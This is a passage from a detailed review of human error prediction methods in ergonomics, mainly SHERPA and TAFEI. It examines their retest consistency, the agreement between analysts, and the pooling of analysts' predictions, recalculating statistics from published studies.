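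Salmon, King and colleagues (2023) reported the largest recent test in healthcare in *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*. They trained 67 healthcare practitioners in Queensland to use Net-HARMS on the tasks involved in giving patients medication. Compared with an expert analysis, the practitioners' predictions had poor validity for both risks in single tasks and emergent risks. Unfamiliarity with hospitals is an unlikely explanation, given their jobs. The result shows that working in a field and attending a training session are not enough to ensure valid predictions. It does not directly contradict Stanton and colleagues' expectation that domain experts would outperform students, because the method and the standard were different.

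The same practitioners also used AcciMap, which arranges the causes of an accident by level, from the front line up to government. They did well at placing causes at the correct level of the healthcare system, and moderately well at identifying how the causes were related. Error prediction requires analysts to think of risks from nothing, which is much harder than choosing among a few levels, so a high score for placing causes does not show that they can predict errors.

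Giving medication would be a good task for testing error predictions against real events. Nurses do this several times a day on most wards, the steps are well defined, and observers could compare what each patient received with what the doctor had prescribed. Researchers could ask nurses to predict errors on one ward, then score the predictions against a few hundred observed doses. The rarest and most harmful mistakes would probably not appear, but researchers would at least learn whether anyone had predicted the common ones.

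### Valid or merely useful

Poor results like these have led some researchers to ask whether reliability and validity are the right tests. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2020) presents separate answers from seven researchers who develop or use methods for analysing whole organisations.

Gemma Read argues that not every method needs the standard kinds of evidence. Read relies on Annett's 2002 distinction between evaluative methods, which measure something such as fatigue, and analytic methods, which help people understand a complex system. Independent measurements of fatigue should agree, but for an analytic method, on this view, it is enough that the analyst collects data in the way the underlying model requires. Guy Walker goes further and suggests that ordinary ideas of reliability suit well-understood, deterministic systems,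 whereas concepts such as mental workload are human constructs that researchers keep or drop depending on whether they help.

Neville Stanton finds it worrying that anyone has to ask the question. He asks why engineers should take ergonomists seriously if ergonomists said they had no idea whether their methods were reliable or valid. Baber and Young agree, and argue that claims about a method's effectiveness require consistent standards for describing and reporting methods.

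Stanton's position is more convincing for error prediction. Annett's distinction works for a diagram that helps a team discuss how a hospital runs, because the diagram need not predict anything. But a list of errors that people will make is a set of predictions, which can be wrong. Designers and regulators will use that list in the same way even if the method is called analytic.

Paul Salmon defends validity but is less sure about reliability. In Salmon's experience, a front-line worker, a manager and a regulator produce entirely different analyses of the same system because each knows a different part of it, and the combined analysis is richer. Low agreement between people in different jobs is therefore not a fault, but this reasoning does not excuse two nurses from the same ward who produce different lists, or one nurse whose list changes from month to month. Stanton similarly allows that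 high reliability may be undesirable when people use a method creatively, since it could restrict the alternatives they consider, but says that large safety-critical projects need much more of it because someone has to integrate the analysts' results.

Stanton also writes that the perceptions of users in design and engineering will matter most in the end. But in *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber reject user opinion as a way to judge a method. The two statements are compatible only if the first is about which methods people will adopt and the second is about which methods work. Practical comparisons often mix these questions. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Lynas and Haight used workshop outcomes and participants' feedback to judge which of four methods, including STPA, was the most effective and the most acceptable to users. Britain's Health and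 Safety Executive (HSE) drew on published literature, opinion and in some cases personal communication with the methods' authors for its 2009 review of human reliability methods, and warned that the published information on many tools was incomplete.

Better evidence is scarce partly because formal studies take so much time and effort. According to Salmon, a formal study needs enough participants willing to do a long analysis twice, identical training for all of them, and a panel of experts or a finished standard to score against. The data from one such study took well over six months to analyse. Read suspects that ergonomists also have too many methods to test them all properly, and proposes that they agree on a core set and test it together over several years.

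## Whether an analyst repeats the same predictions

An organisation that commissions an error analysis usually receives one list of predicted errors. If the same analyst would have written a different list a month later, some of the entries in the first are there by chance. Researchers have tested how consistent people's predictions are with SHERPA and TAFEI by asking them to analyse the same task two or three times.

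| Method and task | Analysts | Occasions | Correlation between occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA, vending machine | 25 students | Three | 0.32 to 0.65 |
| TAFEI, vending machine | 36 students | Three, a week apart | 0.46 (first and second); 0.36 (first and third); 0.67 (second and third) |
| SHERPA, airliner landing | 8 engineers | Two, four weeks apart | About 0.7 |

The SHERPA range for the vending machine comes from Stanton and Stevenage's 1998 study, as quoted by Stanton and Baber in *Validating TAFEI*. Stanton and Baber call the TAFEI figure of 0.67 perfectly acceptable there, but in *Error by design* they describe the coefficients for both methods as moderate and suggest that the students' inexperience may explain them. That paper also swaps the usual labels, using "intra-analyst" for differences between analysts and "inter-analyst" for one analyst's changes over time.

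Stanton and Baber say that the ticket machine study found much higher values for experts, which they take as support for the idea that experience helps. That study had only two analysts, and a correlation between two people's scores on two occasions can only be +1 or −1, so the values must measure something else. The 0.8 that *Validating TAFEI* quotes for the same experts measures sensitivity, not consistency over time.

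The samples are too small to rank the methods. With 25 students, a coefficient of 0.32 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, and one of 0.65 with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. With eight engineers, even a coefficient of 0.7 is compatible with almost no relationship.

### Equal scores from different lists

The vending machine coefficients correlate the students' SIs. They show whether the students who scored well once also scored well the next time, but not whether a student named the same errors. The invented student below uses the real list of vending machine errors:

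| | First occasion | Second occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | Fails to put coins in; fails to press the letter; fails to turn the handle; fails to pick up change | Puts in the wrong coins; puts in too little money; presses the wrong letter; presses the wrong number |
| False alarm | Fails to pick up the item | Leaves after putting coins in |
| SI | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The two lists have no entry in common, but each has four of the nine observed errors and one false alarm, so the SI is (4/9 + 1 − 1/69) / 2 both times. In a class where each student predicted four real errors or fewer, every student could get the same score twice from two entirely different lists. The scores would then correlate perfectly although nobody had repeated a prediction.

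Simple percentage agreement would not reveal the problem either. The student left 68 of the 78 possible errors unmarked on both occasions, which gives 87% agreement, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be slightly below zero.

A correlation between scores can also understate how consistent analysts are. Suppose that every student in a class predicts eight or nine of the nine real errors and that chance decides which students miss one. The correlation would be close to zero because the students barely differ in ability, but each student's two lists would share at least seven hits. Low reliability limits validity if reliability means agreement between the lists, but not if it means the correlation between scores, since these students' predictions would be nearly perfect despite the very low correlation. In the TAFEI study, one extra hit raised a student's SI by 0.06, more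 than half of the standard deviation of 0.1, so changing a single entry could move a student well up or down the ranking.

An appendix to *Validating TAFEI* lists how many of the 36 students predicted each error on each occasion. Sixteen students predicted on the first occasion that a customer would fail to put coins in, and 21 did on the second. The number who predicted it both times could be anything from one to 16. The totals therefore give only the minimum number of students who changed their predictions. For example, the number predicting that a customer would fail to turn the handle fell from 19 to 12, so at least seven students dropped that prediction.

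### What correlated at 0.7 on the flight deck

Harris and colleagues do not specify which quantity correlated at "circa 0.7". Their table of results gives every engineer's counts on both occasions, so readers can test the candidates:

| Quantity | Correlation between occasions |
|---|---|
| SI, as published | 0.29 |
| SI, with analyst 5's first row corrected | Under 0.1 |
| Number of hits | 0.26 |
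| Number of predictions | 0.54 |
| Number of false alarms | 0.69 |

The 0.7 therefore cannot refer to the engineers' SIs. Most of the 0.29 comes from analyst 5, who had the lowest SI both times and whose first row contains the apparent arithmetic error. The ranking of the other engineers changed a good deal. Analysts 4 and 8 were among the bottom three the first time and tied for first with analyst 6 the second time.

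In the table, only the number of false alarms has a correlation close to 0.7. Harris and colleagues may have used it or calculated something else from the original answers. If they used false alarms, the coefficient shows that engineers who listed many unconfirmed errors once tended to do so again. That result depends on Analysts 4 and 7, who raised the most false alarms on both occasions. Among the other six engineers, the correlation is only about 0.1.

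The counts also set a minimum for how many hits an engineer's two lists shared. Analyst 3's SI barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.66, with 52 hits and then 44 out of 104 reported errors. Those total only 96, so the two lists may have had no hits in common. Analyst 4's SI rose from 0.66 to 0.76, but the second list missed only six reported errors, so it must have repeated at least 56 of the 62 original hits. Analyst 3 may therefore have been much less consistent than Analyst 4 about which errors to list, despite having the steadier SI.

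### Shifts in the threshold for a credible error

Analyst 4 went from 62 to 98 hits and from 76 to 116 false alarms. The share of predictions that matched a reported error hardly changed, so much of the increase came from the analyst being more willing to call an error credible.

A lower threshold explains only part of the increase in hits. An analyst who becomes less strict normally adds weaker candidates, so the share of predictions that match real errors should fall. As a rough estimate from the standard model of signal detection theory, an analyst with analyst 4's initial ability, but lenient enough to raise 116 false alarms, would have made about 77 hits. The lower threshold therefore accounts for about 15 of the 36 extra hits. The other 21 suggest that the analyst had also become better at telling real errors from imaginary ones, perhaps through practice.

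Analyst 1 moved in the opposite direction, from 71 hits and 66 false alarms to 51 and 43. The list shrank from 137 errors to 94, while the share that matched pilots' reports rose slightly, from 52% to 54%. According to the model, a stricter threshold accounts for more than half of the lost hits. A design team given the second list instead of the first would have had 43 fewer errors to consider, 20 of which pilots had reported.

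An analyst may have the same opinion of a doubtful error both times and still list it only once, because their threshold for including errors has shifted. For someone who needs a complete list, this is as bad as a real change of mind. A clearer rule about what to include would help with a shifting threshold, but would do little for an analyst who cannot recognise the real errors.

Practice does not seem to move the threshold in a consistent direction. According to Harris and colleagues, students in Stanton and Stevenage's study raised fewer false alarms over time while their hits stayed about the same. That pattern should have raised the students' average SI, but the average fell from 0.76 to 0.73. Among the engineers, total hits and total false alarms both rose.

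### Methods that leave less to judgement

If changing judgements make analysts inconsistent, methods that require less judgement should give more consistent results. Stanton and Young (1999), in *A Guide to Methodology in Ergonomics*, report evidence of this from the radio-cassette study. Novices applied a range of ergonomics methods to the device twice, two weeks apart. Results from the two occasions showed a statistically significant correlation for only three methods: observation, link analysis (which records how often a user moves between controls) and the keystroke-level model (which estimates how long a task takes by adding up standard times for each small action). Stanton and Young note that the methods with the best results overall covered very narrow aspects of performance.

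The retest results for SHERPA, checklists, heuristics and HTA were not statistically significant. The HTA result suggests that an analyst who also has to write the task breakdown will probably be less consistent than those in the vending machine and flight deck retests, who were given a finished one. Stanton and Young could not calculate a figure for TAFEI because too few participants finished within the four hours allowed.

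Statistical significance is a crude test of consistency in such a small study. If each correlation rested on eight pairs of scores, it would have had to exceed about 0.71 to be significant, so a method could fall short of significance with the same coefficient that the flight deck study reported for SHERPA. The radio-cassette results therefore do not show whether SHERPA users were consistent.

The participants rated SHERPA, checklists, HTA and the keystroke-level model among the methods more likely to produce the same result on successive occasions. The retest supported that rating for the keystroke-level model but not for the other three. A fixed procedure and a neat table may make an analysis seem repeatable even though the analyst still decides what goes in the table.

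In this book, Stanton and Young also included retest reliability in their estimate of a method's monetary value, multiplying it by inter-analyst agreement and validity. A critic objected that inconsistency already lowers measured validity, so the formula counts the same fault twice. Stanton and Young accepted that the formula could omit reliability. The objection is sound if researchers measure validity on analysts' ordinary, inconsistent lists, as they did here.

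### Students who had seen the answers

The TAFEI students saw the record of customers' errors before they repeated their analysis, so their later scores partly reflect how well they had learned the answers. Stanton and Baber wanted the students to learn as people do in modern training courses, where feedback is normal. *Error by design* describes the TAFEI sessions but does not mention the feedback.

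The clearest sign of such learning is the error of pushing the machine's flap too early, which one student predicted in the first session, 11 in the second and 14 in the third. Few people would think of this error from a task description, but it is easy to remember after seeing it on a list. According to the appendix, it accounts for 10 of the 22 hits the group gained between the first two sessions.

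The appendix also casts doubt on the size of the improvement. The main table gives 4.3, 5.4 and 5.4 hits per student in the three sessions, but the appendix's counts work out at 4.4, 5.0 and 4.9, a gain of only about half a hit per student.

Some changes do not fit the idea that students memorised the answers. The number who predicted that a customer would put coins in and then walk away rose from 11 to 14 to 19, although the record showed that nobody had done so. Predictions that a customer would fail to turn the handle became less common, although customers did make that error. Many students evidently paid little attention to the record or forgot it.

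These differences in attention could have affected the correlations, so neither is a clean measure of how consistently people use TAFEI. Students who studied the record would tend to score better than those who ignored it in both the second and third sessions. This would help to explain why the correlation between those sessions was higher, at 0.67, even if students had become no more consistent in applying TAFEI. Feedback could also have lowered the correlation of 0.46 between the first and second sessions, because some students learned more from it than others.

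### A better retest

A sound retest would compare the two lists error by error. For each analyst, researchers would report how many hits on the second list were repeated from the first and how many were new, then do the same for false alarms. They would also need to state how much overlap to expect by chance. If analyst 3 had picked reported errors at random both times, the two sets of 52 and 44 hits would have shared about 22, so an overlap of that size would not indicate consistency.

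Separate hit and false alarm rates for each occasion would show whether an analyst had become more lenient. Researchers could learn more by asking analysts to rate how likely each possible error is instead of answering yes or no. An analyst who ranked the errors in the same order both times but used a different cutoff for predicting them would have changed only in leniency.

Researchers in a neighbouring field already use a design suited to testing whether analysts repeat their predictions. *Inter- and intra-rater reliability of the OCRA checklist method* (2020) reports a study in which 11 ergonomists rated ten videos of manual work on two occasions, using a checklist for the risks of repetitive arm movements. Because the videos kept the tasks identical, each rating could be compared with the same ergonomist's other rating of the same task. Studies of error prediction could use the same approach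 with a fixed set of task steps and error modes.

The analysts should receive no feedback until the retest is over. Stanton and Baber used only one machine because a second might have been easier or harder, which would have obscured any effect of practice. Researchers who also want to study practice could use two machines and start half of the analysts on each. The analysts could then get feedback on their first machine without learning the answers for the second.

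The interval should be long enough for analysts to forget their own lists, since an analyst who copies from memory will look consistent even if the method is unreliable. A week is probably too short for a list of about six errors. Four weeks is safer for a list of more than a hundred, but nobody has established how long is enough. Researchers could find out by retesting groups at different intervals and checking where agreement stops falling.

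Comparing two methods by their score correlations would also take far more people than any of these studies had. Researchers would need about 160 analysts for each method to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between true correlations of 0.5 and 0.7. Error-by-error comparison makes better use of a small group because each analyst contributes dozens or hundreds of judgements instead of a single pair of scores.

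## Whether different analysts predict the same errors

An analyst who predicts the same errors every time might still disagree with other analysts, and the errors a design team learned about would then depend on which analyst it asked. The main studies of SHERPA and TAFEI give little direct evidence on whether analysts agree, because the researchers scored each analyst's list against the observed errors but didn't compare the lists with each other. Two analysts can get the same score by predicting different errors.

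Some published applications of SHERPA can also hide disagreement because they report only a list that everyone has agreed on, as *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression* does. In *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, one researcher drafted the analysis, two colleagues reviewed it until all three agreed, and a nurse trainer then checked it. Reviewers who start from a draft can easily dispute its contents, but they may well miss an error that its author missed.

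Stanton and Young come closest to an exception in *A Guide to Methodology in Ergonomics*, where they report that the analysts who applied SHERPA to the radio-cassette machine reached acceptable agreement on the second occasion. But they measured agreement by kurtosis, which describes the shape of a set of results. Kurtosis is positive when most results cluster around a peak and a few lie far out, and negative when the results are spread more flatly. It does not depend on how wide the spread is.

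If six of eight analysts list 20 errors each, one lists 10 and one lists 30, the kurtosis is +1, which would count as agreement. If four analysts list 19 errors and four list 21, the kurtosis is −2, which would count as disagreement, although these totals are much closer together. Even identical totals would not show that the analysts had listed the same errors. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, a later test of three whole-organisation methods, does not show whether different analysts predict the same errors, because it examined whether analysts agreed with themselves and with an expert, not with each other.

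### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two people make the same judgement. It can be high mainly because few items fit the category being judged. Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, describe two researchers who each decided which of 52 customer comments were about a website's appearance. Both chose the same three comments, one researcher chose two more, and neither chose the other 47. They therefore agreed on 50 of the 52 comments, or 96%.

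Kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the average agreement the two researchers would reach if each picked as many comments as before, but at random. In this example it is 86%, which gives a kappa of 0.73. A kappa of 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance level. On a widely used scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate and up to 0.80 substantial.

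Any-two agreement is the number of items that both people named divided by the number that at least one of them named, so items that neither named don't count. The two researchers had three of five comments in common, so their any-two agreement is 60%. For more than two people, the figure is the average over all pairs.

Lewis and Sauro recommend kappa when people classify a fixed set of items, and any-two agreement when people search for problems, because nobody can count the problems that both people overlooked. Error prediction falls between these cases. SHERPA and TAFEI provide a grid of possible errors, so a researcher can count the entries that two analysts both left blank. But a blank entry may mean that the analyst considered the error and rejected it, or never thought of it.

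Any-two agreement does not correct for chance, and it cannot be high when one list is much longer than the other. In the flight deck study, where the engineers' hit rates varied widely, one engineer listed 67 errors on the first occasion and another listed 169. Even if the longer list contained every error on the shorter one, their any-two agreement would be only 40%.

### An estimate for TAFEI

The appendix to *Validating TAFEI* gives totals that can be used to estimate agreement between the 36 students. The table below shows the totals for 12 errors in the first session, before the students had seen any feedback, and the chance that two randomly chosen students agreed on each error.

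| Error | Students who predicted it | Chance that two students agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to pick up change | 29 | 68% |
| Presses wrong letter | 27 | 61% |
| Presses wrong number | 25 | 56% |
| Fails to press letter | 19 | 49% |
| Fails to turn handle | 19 | 49% |
| Fails to put coins in | 16 | 49% |
| Puts wrong coins in | 13 | 53% |
| Fails to pick up item (not observed) | 13 | 53% |
| Leaves after putting coins in (not observed) | 11 | 56% |
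| Fails to press number (not observed) | 9 | 61% |
| Puts too little money in | 8 | 64% |
| Pushes flap too early | 1 | 94% |

The students divided almost evenly over several errors. Nineteen predicted that a customer would fail to turn the handle and 17 did not, so two students picked at random were slightly more likely to disagree than to agree. They agreed most about pushing the flap too early, but only because nearly all of them overlooked it.

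Stanton and Baber did not calculate agreement from these totals, so the figures below were calculated for this report. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two people. Its observed agreement is the average of the last column, 59.5%. The students marked 190 of 432 possible entries (12 errors times 36 students), or 44%. Two people who each mark 44% of entries at random will both mark an entry 19.3% of the time and both leave it blank 31.4% of the time, so chance agreement is 50.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.595 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or 0.18.

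However, the students' table of device states had 78 cells, not 12. If no student predicted an error in any of the other 66, they agreed completely on those cells, and kappa rises to 0.51.

| | 12 listed errors | All 78 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 59.5% | 93.8% |
| Chance agreement | 50.7% | 87.4% |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Any-two agreement | 37% | 37% |
| Any-two agreement expected by chance | 28% | 4% |

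The students' predictions show slight agreement on the usual scale (0.18) over the 12 errors that at least one of them predicted, and moderate agreement (0.51) over all 78 cells. Both values are arithmetically correct, but the second also counts as agreement the 66 cells for which no student predicted an error.

The any-two figure is the same in both columns because it leaves out errors that neither student named. On average, two students shared 2.8 of the 7.7 errors that at least one of them had predicted. The 37% is the ratio of these averages, because the published totals do not include each pair's lists. This overlap is little better than chance if the students were choosing from 12 plausible errors, but far better if they were choosing from 78.

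The students must have predicted some errors in the other 66 cells, contrary to the assumption that they predicted none. They averaged 1.5 false alarms each, or about 54 in total, and the three unobserved errors in the appendix account for only 33, so about 21 must be in those cells. Kappa over the 78 cells would fall to 0.44 and any-two agreement to 32% if each of these was a different error, but the figures would stay at 0.51 and 37% if they all concerned the same one.

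The lower value of kappa understates agreement, because the list of 12 leaves out any plausible error that every student considered and rejected. Adding 12 such errors to the list would raise kappa from 0.18 to 0.41. The higher value probably overstates agreement, because many of the 78 cells may be impossible or legal moves. Any-two agreement is more useful to a designer who wants to know whether a second student would have handed in the same list. The two students' lists would have had roughly a third of their combined entries in common.

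Practice did not make the students' lists more alike. Over the 12 errors, kappa was 0.14 in the second session and 0.16 in the third, even though by then all the students had had access to the record of customers' errors. Any-two agreement rose to 40%, but the students were predicting more errors, which makes chance overlap more likely.

### Classifying errors and rating risks

People agree much more when they are asked to classify a given error. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) tested a scheme that investigators use to sort the human causes of accidents into 19 categories. They asked 125 safety professionals from two-day training workshops to classify 95 causes taken from real industrial accidents, five for each category, and to repeat the task two weeks later. The classifications were reliable both between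 participants and over time, and participants agreed slightly more with their own earlier answers than with each other. Two participants guessing at random would have agreed only about one time in 19, so chance can explain very little of the agreement.

Surgical reviewers have achieved similar results. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, reviewers assessed 430 deaths of surgical patients for non-technical errors, such as poor communication or decision-making. Kappa was 0.89 for whether such an error had occurred and between 0.79 and 0.92 for each of four types of error. It was lower, at 0.69, for all four types together, because reviewers had more ways to differ.

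These reviewers had an account of what had happened, and the HFACS participants had a written cause, but an analyst who predicts errors has only a task description. For two analysts to agree on a prediction, both must think of the same error, judge it credible, and describe it similarly enough for a researcher to match the two entries. High agreement in accident coding therefore does not show that analysts would agree on a list of predictions, even if they used the same categories.

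Analysts who are given the same hazard may still disagree about its risk. In *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, Carvalho and Melo asked 44 analysts to rate six hazards in an airbag factory, such as tripping, noise and being hit by a fork-lift truck. The analysts used four methods that combine ratings of likelihood, severity and sometimes other factors into one of five risk levels. They all received the same descriptions, pictures and videos, and 39 repeated the ratings five months later.

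Carvalho and Melo measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and also suits ordered scales. They treated values below 0.6 as low. For the overall risk level, alpha was 0 to 0.3 between analysts and 0.2 to 0.6 between analysts' ratings and their own earlier ones. Two analysts could therefore set different priorities for a factory from the same list of hazards.

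The analysts agreed more about severity than about likelihood. For severity, alpha was between 0.25 and 0.5, although more than 80% of ratings matched for some hazards. Percentage agreement can be high while alpha is low if most analysts give everything the same rating, just as the students mostly left the same cells blank.

In HET, the assessment of an interface depends on such ratings, so two analysts who predict the same error but rate it differently could reach opposite conclusions about the design.

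### The evaluator effect

The largest body of evidence about people who have to find problems for themselves comes from usability research. Evaluators inspect a website or program, or watch people use it, and list the problems they notice. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same four videotaped test sessions. Together the evaluators reported 93 problems. All four reported 20% of these, while 46% were each reported by just one evaluator.

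Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviewed 11 studies of three common evaluation methods. Average any-two agreement ranged from 5% to 65%, and no method was consistently better than the others. Evaluators disagreed about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones, and in simple systems as well as complex ones. They also disagreed when using cognitive walkthrough, a strict procedure in which the evaluator asks set questions about each step of a task. Cognitive walkthrough resembles SHERPA more closely than the other two methods do, so this finding is a reason to doubt that a fixed procedure is enough to make analysts predict the same errors.

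In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro later collected 33 figures for any-two agreement, with a median of 27%. The lowest, 4%, came from a comparison in which four teams tested the same calendar program, each choosing its own tasks, users and methods. Only one of the 162 problems they reported was found by all four teams.

Much of the variation depends on how much the evaluators had in common. For studies in which everyone watched the same test sessions, Sauro gives a median agreement of 59%, based on nine figures, but Sauro's table marks ten such figures, and their median is about 51%. The median of the other 23 is 17%, the same level that MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* gives for studies with few controls. Evaluators therefore agree much more when they watch the same sessions, but they still disagree about roughly half of the problems.

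A larger test with experienced professionals also found substantial disagreement. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) had nine professionals analyse videos of moderated sessions and ten analyse videos of unmoderated ones. On average, each participant reported about a third of the problems their group found. Among problems that at least one participant considered critical or serious, the average share was 50% for moderated sessions and 40% for unmoderated ones. These percentages measure each participant's share of the group's total rather than any-two agreement, and they depend on the size of the group because each additional evaluator can add new problems to that total.

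The participants also disagreed about how serious the problems were. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% in the moderated sessions and 30% in the unmoderated ones were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

The TAFEI students' estimated agreement of 32% to 37% falls between the typical figures for usability studies with and without shared sessions. The students had the same task breakdown and diagram, which should have made their lists more alike, but they had no recordings of customers making errors. The comparison is rough because the TAFEI appendix sorts predictions into a few broad categories, while usability studies often have dozens of narrower ones.

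### Why analysts disagree

Hertzum and Jacobsen trace the evaluator effect to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. Vague goals lead evaluators to examine different tasks. Similarly, analysts predicting errors may work from different hierarchical task analyses (HTAs). The vending machine and flight deck studies avoided this by giving analysts a finished HTA.

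Analysts who wrote their own HTAs would probably agree less. Stanton and Young's *What price ergonomics?* reports a reliability of 0.23 for HTA, the lowest of the methods they tested, and 0.39 for SHERPA. Both figures are correlations of the kind their book uses to measure one analyst's consistency over time, so they are only indirect evidence about differences between analysts. But two people's task breakdowns are unlikely to match if one person's changes within two weeks.

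Differences in how analysts break a task into steps add to any disagreement about errors. Suppose two analysts each predict 20 errors, 15 of which concern steps that appear in both breakdowns. If any-two agreement on those steps is 37%, the analysts share about eight predictions. The other five predictions on each list cannot match, because they concern steps that only one analyst listed, so overall agreement falls to 25%.

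The vague criterion here is the undefined standard of a "credible" error, which lets analysts set different thresholds. The TAFEI results allow a rough test of how much this mattered. If the students had differed only in their threshold, any student who predicted a given error would also have predicted every error that more students predicted. Given the totals in the appendix, seven students would then have had no hits, one would have had all nine, and the standard deviation of hits would have been about 3.1.

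If the students had instead chosen errors independently, each with the same chance of choosing a given error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.3, close to the published 1.5. Differences in threshold therefore explain little of the disagreement among these students, who mostly seem to have thought of different errors. A stricter definition of "credible" would not have improved their agreement much.

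With SHERPA, the threshold for including an error probably matters more. In the vending machine study, the number of false alarms had a standard deviation of 6.1 with SHERPA and 1.3 with TAFEI, and the longest list on the flight deck was two and a half times as long as the shortest. SHERPA gives every analyst the same error modes to consider, so more of their disagreement is probably about which errors to keep. A written rule, such as including any error that might happen once in a thousand uses, could reduce it, although Carvalho and Melo's results suggest that analysts would also disagree about which errors meet the rule.

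In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber expect analysts with different experience to make different predictions. A pilot who has turned the wrong knob will think of that error sooner than an engineer who has only seen a photograph of the panel. But people with similar experience also disagree. The students did so even though all of them had used the vending machine, and Hertzum and Jacobsen found the evaluator effect among both novices and experienced evaluators. In one study in Sauro's table, practitioners and students both had an average any-two agreement of 37%. In Carvalho and Melo's study, experienced analysts agreed no better on risk levels than inexperienced ones.

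Some of the measured disagreement comes from how researchers compare the analysts' lists. If one analyst writes "presses the wrong key" and another writes "enters F instead of E", the researchers have to decide whether these are the same prediction. According to Sauro, only one of the usability studies explained how its researchers made such decisions.

Which problems count as the same depends on the matching technique. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, 52 novices each used one of four techniques to group the same problem descriptions, such as grouping problems that had similar solutions. The number of groups and the problems grouped together differed between techniques.

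Broader categories raise agreement even when the analysts' views stay the same. For the vending machine, 27 students predicted that a customer would press the wrong letter and 25 predicted that a customer would press the wrong number. If the researchers had recorded both errors as "presses the wrong key", between 27 and all 36 students would have predicted that error, and two randomly chosen students would have agreed about it between 61% and 100% of the time. The list of errors would have been more consistent, but the designer would have learned less from it about which part of the keypad to change.

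## Combining the predictions of several analysts

Disagreement between analysts has one benefit: an analyst may list an error that another has overlooked. Pooling makes use of this by merging several analysts' lists into one. If each analyst independently has a chance p of predicting a particular error, the chance that all n analysts on a panel miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them predicts it is therefore:

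1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In their first session, 8 of the 36 students who applied TAFEI to the vending machine predicted that a customer would put in too little money. A panel of five such students would have a 72% chance of predicting this error, because 1 − (28/36)⁵ is 0.72. Only one student predicted that a customer would push the flap too early, so a panel of five would have a 13% chance of predicting that error.

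| Error | Students who predicted it | Panel of three | Panel of five | Panel of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses wrong letter | 27 of 36 | 98% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Fails to turn handle | 19 of 36 | 89% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Puts too little money in | 8 of 36 | 53% | 72% | 92% |
| Pushes flap too early | 1 of 36 | 8% | 13% | 25% |

Panels help most with errors that a fair minority of analysts notice, and very little with errors that almost nobody thinks of. For example, a panel would need 82 students to have a 90% chance of predicting the flap error.

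### Shared blind spots

Putting an analyst's overall hit rate into the formula overstates how well a panel performs. The TAFEI students predicted 48% of the nine observed errors on average. If p were 0.48 for every error, five students would together predict 96% of them, or 8.7 of the nine. Applying the formula to each error separately gives 7.6, because the students tended to miss the same errors.

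The engineers in the flight deck study also tended to miss the same errors. If the eight engineers' misses on the first occasion had been independent, the chance of all eight missing a given error would have been less than one in a thousand. Yet none of their lists included five of the 57 types of error that pilots reported, probably because the engineers had the same training and materials.

Software inspectors, who read documents or code to find defects, also gain less from extra colleagues than the formula suggests. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a controlled experiment in which two inspectors were significantly more effective than one, but four did little better than two. Under the formula, if each inspector independently found 40% of the defects, two would find 64% and four would find 87%.

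The choice of analysts can therefore matter more than their number. If no engineer would think of a certain cockpit error but half of all pilots would, ten engineers would miss it, while one engineer and one pilot would have a 50% chance of finding it. This is the strongest argument for Paul Salmon's practice of combining analyses by people from different parts of an organisation. For the same reason, several runs of one language model may add less than one would expect from their number.

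Adding a second analyst with similar training may contribute little more than having the first analyst repeat the work. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, practitioners used AcciMap to draw links between the causes of a collision. A month later, they repeated 36% of their own links on average, while the median match with another practitioner's links was 27%. The study measured only whether the links matched, not whether the new ones were correct.

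### The 0.9 claimed for pooled SHERPA predictions

Harris and colleagues report the most striking gain from pooling. They put the validity of single analysts at about 0.6 and that of the eight engineers' pooled predictions at about 0.9, which they call "exceptionally high". The pooled table has 52 hits, 5 misses, 4 false alarms and 179 correct rejections, which gives an SI of (52/57 + 1 − 4/183) / 2, or 0.95. The 0.6 figure is lower than the engineers' mean SIs, but the four false alarms are a bigger problem.

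A merged list contains every false alarm from the lists that went into it, so it must have at least as many as the list with the most. Individual engineers raised between 29 and 86 false alarms on the first occasion and between 27 and 116 on the second. If the merged list was scored the same way, it could not have had only four false alarms.

But the pooled table covers only 240 possible errors, against about 373 for single engineers (104 that pilots reported and 269 that they did not). The merged list's best possible score on the larger grid can be worked out by assuming that it found all 104 reported errors and that one engineer's false alarms included everyone else's:

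| | First occasion | Second occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Most false alarms by one engineer | 86 | 116 |
| Highest possible SI for the merged list | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Best SI of a single engineer | 0.75 | 0.76 |

These limits are generous, because different engineers surely raised some different false alarms. If the false alarms had been independent, the merged list from the first occasion would have included about 223 of the 269 unreported errors. Its SI would have been about 0.59, lower than the average engineer's.

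Harris and colleagues may have counted each type of error only once in the pooled table, which would explain why it has 57 reported errors instead of 104. But counting this way would not remove enough false alarms. The number of unreported errors falls by only about a third, from 269 to 183. At that rate, analyst 7's 86 false alarms would fall to nearly 60.

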